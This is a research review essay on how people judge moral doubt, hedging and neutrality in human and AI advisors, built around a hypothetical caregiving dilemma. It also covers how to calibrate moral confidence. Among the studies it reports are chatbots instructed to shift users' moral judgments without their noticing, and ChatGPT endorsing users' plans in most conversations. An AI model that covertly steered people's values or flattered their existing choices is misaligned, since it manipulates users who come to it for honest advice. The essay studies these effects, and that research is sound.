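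People didn't trust speakers more just for being rigid. When Adam could instead divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker, participants trusted the two kinds of speaker about equally. In another dilemma, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. Participants sent 64% of their money to speakers who would kill him to spare him the torture and 51% to speakers who said killing is simply wrong. People seem to trust those who respect what others want and are owed. An advisor who wonders what her father would want now may therefore earn at least as much of Maria's trust as one who is certain that a promise must be kept.

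Predictability may partly explain why people prefer those who refuse to sacrifice one life for five. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes six studies by Martin Turpin and colleagues with 1,988 Americans and 81 members of the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Participants thought people who would make the sacrifice were less moral and less predictable than people who would refuse. When the researchers made the sacrificers seem more predictable, the moral preference for the refusers disappeared. Turpin cautions that the studies only involved killing for a greater good, so it's unclear whether people also mind unpredictable kindness.

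None of those studies varied how sure the speaker was, so we can only infer how doubt affects predictability. A speaker who says "I'm not sure promises matter much" is hard to predict. Someone who says "I would only break a promise to protect a child, and I'm not sure this is such a case" also expresses doubt, but the listener has a fairly good idea of what that person will do next time.

People's preferences also depend on the speaker's role. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 people. Some of the dilemmas set family against strangers, such as whether Janet should spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding homes for families after a flood. People preferred someone who put family first as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. The first study asked about friends, spouses, bosses and political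 leaders, and an advisor could resemble any of them. If Maria thinks of her advisor as a friend, she will probably expect it to care about what she owes her father. She might want more detachment from a social worker.

### Tolerance or a lack of seriousness

A speaker can sound unsure about a moral question by declining to say that anyone is wrong. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge moral relativists, who think a moral claim is true only relative to someone's standards, and objectivists, who think it is true or false regardless of anyone's standards. The researchers propose that taking either position in conversation mainly shows others how much disagreement the speaker will tolerate.

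In the first study, 210 Americans read how a man called John had answered a question about moral disagreements. The relativist John said that each side "can be correct according to their own moral standards". The objectivist John said there could be at most one correct answer. Participants thought the relativist more tolerant, more empathic and of better character, and preferred him as a colleague, neighbour or friend. Their ratings of how seriously each man took morality did not differ significantly. In a second study, 200 people judged both kinds of speaker side by side. The results were much the same, except that the objectivist seemed to take morality more seriously.

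The findings so far favour speakers who won't call anyone wrong, but those speakers were talking about morality in general. In a third study, 440 people judged speakers who took a position on particular issues, drawn from a set of 44, and either shared or opposed the participant's view. Relativists again seemed more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists more serious, whether or not they agreed with the participant. But participants rated the character of relativists higher when the speaker disagreed with them, and that of objectivists higher when the speaker agreed.

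This makes sense if people want their opponents to be tolerant and their allies to be steadfast. The preference for objectivist allies was strongest on incest between father and daughter, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd. Moss and colleagues offer this pattern tentatively, because they noticed it after seeing the results. It fits the everyday observation that "it depends on your standards" sounds polite when the subject is white lies but alarming when it is a massacre. A further analysis suggests that the reversal came mainly from participants who were themselves objectivists about the issue.

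Relativism differs from doubt, however, because a relativist can be sure of her own view and an objectivist can have no idea which answer is correct. "I'm not sure whether your promise still binds you" implies that there is a correct answer, whereas "it binds you if you think it does" makes the answer depend on what you think. Listeners may not distinguish the two, since most of Theisen's participants understood moral doubt as doubt about their own values or their culture's. The finding applies most directly to an advisor that answers Maria with a neutral survey of what different people think. She will probably find the advisor tolerant, but if she already feels strongly that she must keep her word, she may also find it a little spineless.

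Moral humility is closer to honest doubt. *Moral Humility* (Vallabha, 2025) defines it as awareness of one's own moral limitations, openness to moral learning, and respect for others' moral strengths. Across ten studies with 10,978 people, Vallabha built a questionnaire to measure it and found it distinct from relativism. Vallabha also tested five ways of increasing it, some of which worked more consistently than others. Morally humble people were less hostile towards political opponents and more willing to compromise and have contact with them.

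That is a reason to want moral advisors to be humble, but these findings are about how humble people regard others. Someone who knows they could be wrong can still sound weak to a person who wants an ally, as the advantage of objectivist allies in Moss and colleagues' study suggests.

### A hidden opinion

Refusing to take a side is riskier than any of this, because listeners may not believe that the speaker is neutral. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, report 11 experiments with 4,383 people. In the first, 301 participants read about a public figure who was asked about abortion, Confederate statues or kneeling during the national anthem, and who replied that the issue was complex and that they couldn't take a side. Only the issue and the audience varied. Participants then guessed the speaker's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly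 conservative). Their guesses averaged −0.89 when the audience was conservative and +1.11 when it was liberal. Participants evidently reasoned that a speaker who agreed with the audience would have said so.

Another experiment compared staying neutral with disagreeing openly. A businessman who is thinking of running for office says that the anthem question is "quite complex", and then either says he can't take a side or states a view that most of his audience rejects. The 401 participants rated how sincere, trustworthy and honest he was, and he averaged 3.48 out of 7 when he stayed neutral and 5.39 when he disagreed. Even participants who shared the audience's view rated him higher for disagreeing with them (5.01) than for staying neutral (3.25).

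In both versions the businessman admits that the question is complex, but participants trusted him much less when he gave no verdict. This is as close as the experiments come to comparing a refusal with a qualified verdict, although calling a question complex is a milder admission than saying that one might be wrong.

Ruttan, DeCelles and Adams (2025), in *Indifferent or Impartial?*, found a smaller penalty. In one of their studies, about 900 people judged someone who had posted on Facebook about affirmative action. Neutral posters scored 3.89 for trustworthiness, practically the same as the 3.85 for posters who disagreed with the participant, but they scored lower for honesty, at 4.14 against 4.64. In another of the studies, participants judged a neutral politician more cowardly and more deceitful than one who disagreed with them, but not significantly less trustworthy. Neutrality seems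 to damage a speaker's reputation for candour in particular. Two of the three words in Silver and Shaw's trust measure were "sincere" and "honest", which may be why they found a much larger penalty. Adams describes a harsher overall judgment in the University of Virginia's *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, saying that people see neutral speakers as "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint".

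The two teams also disagree about what causes the distrust. Silver and Shaw attribute it to suspicion that the speaker is hiding an opposing view. Ruttan and colleagues found that participants still judged neutral speakers less favourably after the analysis controlled for what participants thought the speaker privately believed. But participants rated that belief on a scale from opposing the policy to favouring it, so a supporter and an opponent of affirmative action who each suspected a neutral speaker of siding against them would have given opposite answers. Unless the analysis accounted for each participant's own view, the control would have missed much of the suspicion that Silver and Shaw describe.

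People who stay neutral don't expect this reaction. Silver and Shaw found that staying neutral strongly appealed to people who imagined being put on the spot. In one study by Ruttan and colleagues, most of about 100 public relations professionals would have advised a client to be neutral if an interviewer asked about safe injection sites, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Ruttan attributes the mismatch to the fact that a neutral speaker knows whether she is torn or keeping the peace at a family dinner, while everyone else has to guess.

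Silver and Shaw also found that people didn't distrust speakers who seemed to genuinely hold a middle position, or who had nothing to gain by managing the impression they made. So an advisor that doesn't lean either way on Maria's question can say so without harm if she believes it, which is more likely if the question isn't a political one with two known sides. But her own messages may still affect how she interprets neutrality, as the businessman's audience did. If she has written three paragraphs about how she could never forgive herself for breaking her promise, and a friend replies only that there are many ways to look at it, she will probably conclude that the friend thinks she should break it.

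### How doubt about facts differs

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested psychologists' long-held belief that people want their advisors to sound certain, by separating an advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisors. As in earlier research, people rated advisors who were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not mark down an advisor for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another.

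In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured reliance by whether people chose an advisor's forecast over their own. In all but one of these studies, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast if it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true figure), though the difference wasn't always significant. So people can accept a good deal of uncertainty about the world from an advisor who seems to know how large it is.

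Everyday hedges differ in a similar way. Knowledge at Wharton describes seven studies by Demi Oba, Reihane Boghrati and Jonah Berger, who found that "likely" persuades better than "might", and that hedges persuade better when speakers present them as their own view, as in "in my opinion". Listeners took both "likely" and the personal phrasing as signs of confidence. The personal phrasing had less of an advantage when the speaker was a brand. Both "in my opinion" and "I'm not sure" sound modest, but listeners can infer only from the first that the speaker has reached a view.

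Speakers lose credibility when their confidence proves misplaced, as in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues, but Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, show that the grounds for the confidence also matter. They give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong person because the real passenger has an identical twin. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong, while weak evidence damaged trust in one who had been right, since being right by luck doesn't show that a speaker will be right next time.

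If an advisor considering Maria's promise gives a probability that she ought to move her father, the answer may come across more like "not sure" than like a range. That probability describes the advisor's own state of mind, or at least will sound as if it does, whereas a forecaster's probability of rain describes the weather.

Pozzi and Mazzarella's result on lucky speakers suggests how an overconfident moral advisor could lose trust even if no mistake comes to light. Maria can examine the advisor's reasons straight away. If listeners treat poor reasons as they treat poor evidence, she should trust an advisor less for giving a confident verdict on flimsy grounds, even if she agrees with the verdict. These experiments didn't test that on a moral question. The moral experiments also had no listener who, like Maria, had asked for the advice and would have to act on it, so the evidence on moral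 doubt below concerns how onlookers judge a speaker.

| Type of doubt | What listeners infer | Effect on trust | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decision, then a good act | Some temptation to do wrong | Character ratings fall; trust not measured | Moderate: clear when people compared two men, marginal when they judged one woman |
| Slow decision, then a bad act | Some conscience | Character ratings rise; trust not measured | Moderate: two experiments agree, but Robert gained nothing by agonising |
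| Calling it hard to recommend sacrificing one person for five | Some respect for the rule | Speaker seems more moral; no clear change in trust | Weak: one study of 292 people |
| Saying that both sides can be right | Tolerance and empathy, but less seriousness | Character ratings rise if speaker and listener disagree, fall if they agree | Good for relativism, indirect for doubt |
| Declining to take a side | A hidden opinion, or cowardice | As low as for open disagreement, or lower; honesty suffers most | Strong for public controversies, untested for private advice |
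| "Not sure" about a fact | Low confidence | Ratings of the advice fall | Strong |
| A range or probability for a fact | Probably that the event itself is uncertain | No loss; people often rely on the advice more | Strong for forecasts, untested for moral questions |

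## How do people respond when an AI advisor voices moral doubt?

The findings about hesitant people apply to chatbots only if listeners judge a machine's doubt as they would judge a friend's, and there are reasons to think they don't. Listeners took hesitation as a clue to a speaker's motives, but a chatbot has no personal interest, such as an inheritance, to protect. Many people are also wary of a machine's moral advice before they hear it. Few researchers have tested how people respond to a hesitant machine, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with AI advisors that sounded sure of themselves and from an experiment with hedges in a task unrelated to morality.

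### How much trust an AI advisor starts with

People tend to trust a machine less than a human who gives the same moral advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found this in four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas about killing one person to save several, said what they thought should happen, and then saw an advisor's recommendation with a one-sentence reason. Some participants had human experts as advisors and others had AI systems, but the advice was worded the same. Participants with AI advisors trusted them less, were less willing to rely on them on other issues, and said they would put more blame on someone who followed the advice.

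A second study, with 1,030 people, found the same gap and included dilemmas that didn't involve killing. In one, a man must choose between giving his savings to a very effective charity abroad and helping to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. In both studies, people seemed to treat good advice from an AI as a fluke. The more they agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree with them on another moral problem. Agreeing with an AI didn't raise that expectation in the same way.

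Myers and Everett also tested whether trust depends on the kind of advice. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall. In the first study, advisors who gave it lost trust when the killing was the means of saving the others, as when a man smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with him. They gained trust when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a crowded room into a room with one person in it. Most participants themselves favoured diverting the gas. Once the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, utilitarian advisors were trusted less in both kinds of dilemma, whether they were human or AI.

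In the second study, however, human advisors lost more trust than AI advisors did when they recommended a killing. Participants expected machines to be utilitarian and were more surprised when an AI gave the non-utilitarian answer. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore raise options that a human advisor would keep quiet about for fear of looking bad. If that extends to taboo trade-offs, a chatbot could mention Maria's salary and be judged less harshly than her friend would be. People would still trust the chatbot less to begin with, and the experiments didn't test trade-offs between money and the care of a parent.

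Their last study, with 377 people, bears more closely on doubt. In its scenario, an armed man tells an employee called James to kill a random colleague, or everyone else in the building will die. Participants read four advisors' verdicts on three versions of the story. One advisor always said James should kill, and another always said he shouldn't. A third changed from no to yes when the number of people James could save rose from five to about a thousand. The fourth changed its verdict only when the employee was a woman called Julie instead of James.

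Participants placed the most trust in the advisor who always refused and the least in the one swayed by the name. They agreed with the advisor who responded to the numbers about as much as with the one who always refused, but trusted it significantly less. People may therefore trust an advisor less for changing its verdict even when they accept the change. The advisors gave no explanation for changing their verdicts, which a chatbot easily could. The researchers also had not yet told participants that any of the advisors might be an AI. When they then asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one who always said James should kill.

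Some experiments that hid the source of the advice suggest the opposite. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages about why some act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. But explaining why armed robbery is wrong mostly takes clear prose, and the participants weren't seeking advice about what to do.

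*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used harder questions, which readers had sent to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. In a pilot study, members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy compared Appiah's replies with GPT-4's without knowing who had written which. They chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The researchers had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style wouldn't decide the comparison.

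The main experiment, with 642 people, varied what participants knew. Among those who saw only the readers' questions, 72.6% preferred advice from a human expert to advice from an AI. Among those who saw both replies, 53.2% favoured Appiah's when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did when they weren't. Labelling the sources therefore raised the preference for Appiah's reply by about seven points, far less than the 19-point gap between people who saw the labelled replies and people who saw none. The larger gap is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. People who saw no replies said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which reply would be more useful to the reader, and someone could find an AI's reply useful but still want advice from a person.

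According to Terwiesch in Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah's own explanation was that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its training. Advice based on that average would suit most readers of a newspaper column, but it might serve Maria badly if her family takes promises to parents more seriously than the average family does.

People sometimes prefer an AI even when they know it is one, so hiding the source can't be the whole explanation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT and others with another participant. The researchers told them truthfully which it would be. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy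 than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations, and also as more rational and more convincing.

The human advisors in that experiment were strangers doing a short online task. They typed about 65 words per conversation, against ChatGPT's 525, and gave far fewer facts and reasons. ChatGPT also endorsed the other person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. Myers and Everett's participants instead compared a machine with a trained expert who gave the same sentence of advice. So people seem to prefer the human when the advice is identical, but the machine when it gives fuller answers and agrees with them more. At two in the morning, Maria's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a half-asleep brother, and we can learn little about that choice from the comparison with an ethics expert.

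However, people sometimes prefer an advisor that disagrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them replies from three AI advisors to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an artist's residency. The first advisor recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose the third advisor most often, in 40% of cases, about eight percentage points more than the first.

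The questionnaire could only estimate which option someone would favour, so some of these "opposite" recommendations may have been what the person wanted to hear. Even so, participants evidently cared about an advisor's reasons. They were also more cautious about an AI that would act for them. In later tasks, 38% wanted none of the three advisors in that role, compared with 12% when the AI would only be consulted. All the advisors argued confidently, so the experiment can't show whether a doubtful advisor with the right values would have done as well.

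### A robot that hesitates

The most direct test of a hesitant machine is a small, fairly old pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*. In it, 80 German speakers watched a video of Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head with moving eyes and jaw. Immanuel explained the footbridge dilemma and said it would push the man off the bridge to save the five people. It stated this flatly in one version. In the other, it said, "hm, I think, I would probably, hm, push the man off the bridge", and it also spoke more slowly, paused for longer, looked at the viewer less and kept turning its head from side to side.

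Participants rated the hesitant robot almost the same as the firm one. On five-point scales, the firm robot averaged 1.65 for warmth and the hesitant one 1.64. For morality, which included honesty and trustworthiness, they averaged 2.87 and 2.86. About three quarters of participants thought it wrong to push the man, whichever robot they had watched.

Participants also rated how much blame the robot would deserve if it pushed the man. Across all 80 people, the hesitant robot received slightly more blame, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). Stellmach and Lindner reasoned that people who already knew the dilemma might have made up their minds before the robot spoke. Among the 53 people who were new to it, the median blame was 3.5 out of 5 for the firm robot and 5 for the hesitant one (p = .029).

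That result is weak. Stellmach and Lindner tested for a difference only in the direction they had predicted in advance, and an ordinary two-sided test would have put even the second figure slightly above the usual cut-off of .05. They also seem to have turned to the smaller group after the full sample disappointed them. For chatbot designers, extra blame for hesitation is a possibility that deserves a larger experiment.

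Stellmach and Lindner's explanation was that hesitating makes a robot seem more human. Earlier research had found that people blame a human-looking robot more than a mechanical-looking one for sacrificing one person to save five. The second of two experiments in their longer paper of the same name (Stellmach and Lindner, 2019) supports this explanation, since people blamed the uncertain robot more because it struck them as more humanlike. They also suggest that the hesitant robot may have appeared to have thought about what it was doing. People tend to excuse a harmful act somewhat if it looks impulsive, and the firm robot answered at once.

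If human-likeness is the cause, it's unclear how people would respond to a chatbot that hedges. A chatbot already writes like a person and doesn't say "hm" or look away, so a written hedge might not make it seem any more human. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists displays of confidence among the cues that make language models seem humanlike when they give moral advice. Perhaps both confidence and hesitation can seem human, depending on what people expected from the machine.

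When people hesitated over a bad act, their hesitation suggested a conscience to observers, but the robot got no moral credit for hesitating and possibly more blame. The experiments measured different things, since blame for an outcome is not a judgment of character. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a machine will get the same credit for hesitating as a person would.

People may not think that a machine has a conscience or temptations. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people considered using AI either to make moral decisions or to check that others complied with moral standards. They were more willing to use it for checking. In their explanations, 35% of the checking group mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of the decision group. In the decision group, 52% gave reasons such as moral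 situations being too emotional, subjective or complex to leave to a machine.

If this is how people think, Maria is unlikely to suspect a hesitant chatbot of wanting her father's money. She could more easily conclude that it isn't competent to advise her. A hedge could then confirm a doubt that many people already have about machines, whereas the same words from her friend would make her question her friend's loyalty. She might also suspect the company behind the chatbot of protecting itself. Stellmach and Lindner's viewers had no such company in mind, and they weren't asking for advice but only hearing a robot say what it would do itself.

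### From trusting advice to following it

Trust is an attitude towards an advisor and reliance is acting on its advice, and people may rely on an advisor they don't trust much. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, had 1,269 people read an exchange in which someone asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants then judged the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people. When ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, 70% thought it right to push him, compared with 27% when it had argued against. When participants were told that the same replies came from "a moral advisor", the figures were 75% and 18%.

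Krügel and colleagues expected that ChatGPT's ability to argue might explain its influence, so they also tested its advice without the arguments. A bare verdict from ChatGPT influenced participants just as much, with 77% in favour of pushing after one verdict and 23% after the other. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the "moral advisor" rated theirs.

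Krügel and colleagues conclude that people take the advice because of the dilemma itself. Choosing between two terrible options is unpleasant, and any advice offers a way out. A simpler explanation is that people earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey about an imaginary stranger on a bridge accept the easiest answer. Maria has been losing sleep over her decision for months and would probably be harder to sway, but she also has much more reason to want relief.

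It's hard to say how people would respond to hedged advice. If they want someone to make the decision for them, "I lean towards moving him" might not be enough, and they would have to keep thinking. But if advice without reasons influences people as much as advice with reasons, they may not be reading closely, and they might treat a hedged recommendation much like an order. The experiment doesn't help to decide between these predictions because both of ChatGPT's replies gave clear advice.

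People also change their minds after committing to an answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over in Japan judged the footbridge dilemma and the version in which a switch diverts the trolley. They then read ChatGPT's counterarguments to their own answers. In the footbridge case 37% reversed their answer, and in the switch case 32% did. The experiment had no control group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway.

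People were more easily swayed if they had been less confident in their first answer or had found the question harder. How much they trusted AI in general didn't predict whether they changed sides, so wariness of AI may not protect people. Those who bring a moral question to a chatbot are presumably unsure of the answer, which would make them easier to sway.

Talking with a chatbot can change people's moral judgments for weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from duties and rules and another that argued from consequences. In their first study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each group came to give more weight to the kind of reasoning its chatbot had used. Both shifts were still there after two weeks,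 though the shift towards duties had faded a little.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 53 people. Each discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and others with a chatbot given no such instructions. The instructed chatbot shifted people's judgments in both directions, but they didn't notice the influence and found it no more convincing than the other chatbot. The effect was larger two weeks later than on the day, which is surprising because persuasion usually wears off. A sample of 53 is too small to settle whether the effect really grows.

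But the conversations about the malaria charity changed very little. People who had talked to ChatGPT gave away £25.80 of their possible prize on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. None of the differences was significant. This was the only one of these experiments in which people decided what to do with real money of their own.

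The advisor's goal probably matters more than the money. The persuasive chatbots were instructed to push in a particular direction, while the one in the donation experiment only had to advise. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with people who wanted to keep some of the money, it adapted to them, suggesting an average of about £37 when it named a sum, almost the same as the human advisors. A chatbot that does this won't change anyone's mind, but it could make people surer of what they were already inclined to do. For example, someone leaning towards moving her father would hear mostly reasons to move him.

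An AI advisor may also reduce people's willingness to stay undecided. In the first two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to an AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. When people could ask an AI, they almost never declined, although they still could. In a later study, access to AI advice nearly doubled participants' confidence, and putting money at stake didn't restore their caution. These questions had correct answers, unlike the one about Maria's promise. If the effect extends to moral questions, a person may leave a chatbot thinking that a hard question is settled, which would be a loss even if she was already leaning toward the right answer.

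In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had made moral choices alongside an AI described how it influenced them. Those whose AI gave its reasoning thought the AI was more logical than they were and said it lacked empathy. Even so, they let it frame the question. Some had tried to think more rationally in response, and one said that it "led me to think as if it were murder".

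### What a misplaced hedge costs

None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded, so they can't show whether hedging would have reduced its influence. The best recent evidence about hedges and reliance comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which studied recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place in a pattern. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the available pieces, so "the pink piece" may fit several of them. The AI often chose the wrong one without mentioning any doubt.

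The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who took the role of the person giving instructions and said how they would respond to each of the AI's moves. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones, so they were not telling them apart. When the researchers added an exact description of the piece the AI had placed, participants accepted 57% of the wrong moves. The AI sounded just as confident as before, but people could now compare what it had done with what they had asked for.

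The researchers then added hedges to these descriptions in two ways. For one group of participants, they used the correct answers to hedge about half of the AI's wrong moves and none of its correct ones. For another group, they hedged whenever the AI had reported a lot of doubt about which piece the person meant. A real system could use only the second method, because it doesn't have the correct answers. With that method, they hedged 42 moves, 13 of which were correct. The table compares how often people accepted the same moves with the descriptions alone and after the researchers added hedges.

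| How the researchers placed the hedges | Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted once hedges were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the correct answers | Wrong and hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Using the correct answers | Correct and not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| Using the AI's own doubt | Wrong and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Using the AI's own doubt | Correct but hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Using the AI's own doubt | Wrong and not hedged | 56% | 62% |

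With well-placed hedges, people rejected many more of the AI's mistakes, still accepted most of its correct moves, and did about as well as another group who could see the board. The AI's own doubt was a poor guide to its mistakes, and hedges based on it helped people little. People accepted somewhat fewer of the mistakes that carried a hedge, but they also rejected many correct moves they would otherwise have accepted.

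Of the changes in the table, only the fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant. The fall from 87% to 49% rests on those 13 correct moves, and the researchers describe it without testing it separately. The small rise in the last row could easily be chance, rather than a sign that people who see hedges on some moves take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. When the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges, acceptance of the mistakes they had left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%. Participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

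The task was a puzzle with right and wrong pieces, not a moral decision. Still, the experiment shows that "hedge more" is poor advice by itself. Hedging makes people less willing to accept advice, which helps them only if the hedged advice is more likely to be wrong. In this experiment, misplaced caution led people to miss good answers, a risk that chatbot designers sometimes overlook.

The difference between the puzzle and moral advice may also explain why descriptions helped with the puzzle but arguments didn't help with moral advice. Participants could check a description of a puzzle piece against the instruction. Krügel and colleagues' participants could check ChatGPT's argument only against their own sense of what was right, which the argument itself may have influenced. Maria is closer to the people with the puzzle when it comes to the factual parts of her question. If a chatbot says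 it is unsure how her father would cope with a move, she can ask his doctor.

She can't check the chatbot's doubt about the promise in this way. If the chatbot voices doubt when it has good grounds for an answer, she may reject a sound recommendation and keep her father at home, to her children's detriment. If it sounds sure without good grounds, she may follow poorly supported advice.

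## What would it mean for moral doubt to be calibrated?

To hedge in the right places, an advisor has to know how uncertain to be about each question. A weather forecaster can check her confidence against how often her past forecasts were right, but nobody can do this for questions like Maria's, because there is no agreed record of which promises were binding.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that ethics has no "independent check" on who gets things right, or at least none that isn't itself controversial (described in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*). Years of study haven't led philosophers to agree either. A company could appoint a panel of experts to decide which answers are correct, but Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on a moral theory, so choosing the panel would settle part of what it was meant to decide. The family's life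 after the move would offer some evidence, but things can go well for people who broke a promise they should have kept.

There is still reason to suspect that people are too confident about ethics. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) cites research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. The book argues that since people are overconfident on almost every subject where their answers can be checked, we should expect the same in ethics. This is a reason to lower one's confidence, but it doesn't show by how much. To estimate that, an advisor needs a substitute for known correct answers. It could consider how informed people divide over a question, how much confidence rival moral theories deserve, or how well its verdict holds up to rewording and argument.

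### Matching the spread of informed judgment

Suppose 60% of well-informed people would approve of moving Maria's father. An advisor that is 95% confident the move is right differs from them by 0.35, and squaring the difference gives an error of 0.1225. An advisor that is 65% confident has an error of 0.0025. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones.

The scores change if the test treats the majority's verdict as the correct answer. The move then counts as right, with a value of 1, so the 95% advisor has an error of 0.0025 and the 65% advisor an error of 0.1225, which reverses their ranking. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the test compares an advisor with the whole spread of opinion or only with the majority view.

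*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly the second kind of test can go wrong. The paper uses a language task with no moral content, in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. The researchers constructed an ideal predictor that always reported the exact share of people choosing each answer. Its top answer always matched the majority, which counts as correct under the usual measure, but its confidence averaged only about 75% because people disagreed. Its calibration error was therefore 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14. A standard adjustment cut the language model's error to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the distribution of human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

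Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with people's judgments one question at a time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) suggests interpreting such figures by imagining that one person's answer is drawn at random. If 60% of people approve, an advisor minimizes its expected squared error by saying 60%. That error is 0.24, compared with 0.2425 for saying 65% and 0.3625 for saying 95%. Even the best advisor can't get below 0.24 because it can't know whose answer will be drawn.

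Read this way, though, "60%" is a forecast of what people would say, which isn't what Maria asked. The amount of disagreement also doesn't show how much people doubt their answers. A 60–40 split could come from a crowd in which everyone is certain or one in which everyone is wavering, and people who all agree may each be barely convinced. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states the condition for treating a vote share as a probability: among all questions on which an option gets 60% of the vote, that option must be right 60% of the time. We can't check this for moral questions without the missing answer key.

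Majorities have also been badly wrong. Sherman considers what would happen if he gave everyone's moral judgment the same weight as his own. Going by a Gallup poll of Americans, he would more or less suspend judgment on abortion and assisted suicide. But his tentative views on human cloning would have to become high confidence that it is wrong, because a large majority thought so. If the poll included people from the past, it might well favour slavery.

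The best reply is to apply the word "informed" strictly. Opponents of slavery had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting the judgment of slavery's defenders, and many of those defenders relied on false claims about race. We know from subjects with checkable answers that self-interest and misinformation cause errors, so we can discount judgments that depend on them before deciding who is right. In Maria's case, that means giving less weight to the views of a brother who would inherit the house and of anyone who doesn't know what dementia is like at night.

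This doesn't remove every bad majority, since some people who had the same facts as the abolitionists still found slavery acceptable. Statistics alone can't separate good majorities from bad ones either. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) estimated how reliable each annotator was instead of taking the majority as the truth. But its annotators were identifying moral content in texts, which is easier than giving moral verdicts, and its method infers reliability largely from how people's labels fit together, so it would have made a lone abolitionist look like a careless annotator.

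The spread of opinion is evidence about how confident an advisor should be, but it doesn't settle the question. If people as thoughtful and well informed as the advisor split 60–40, the advisor should be able to explain what the 40% have missed before it claims to be 95% sure. If it can't, it should be much less confident.

### Dividing confidence among moral theories

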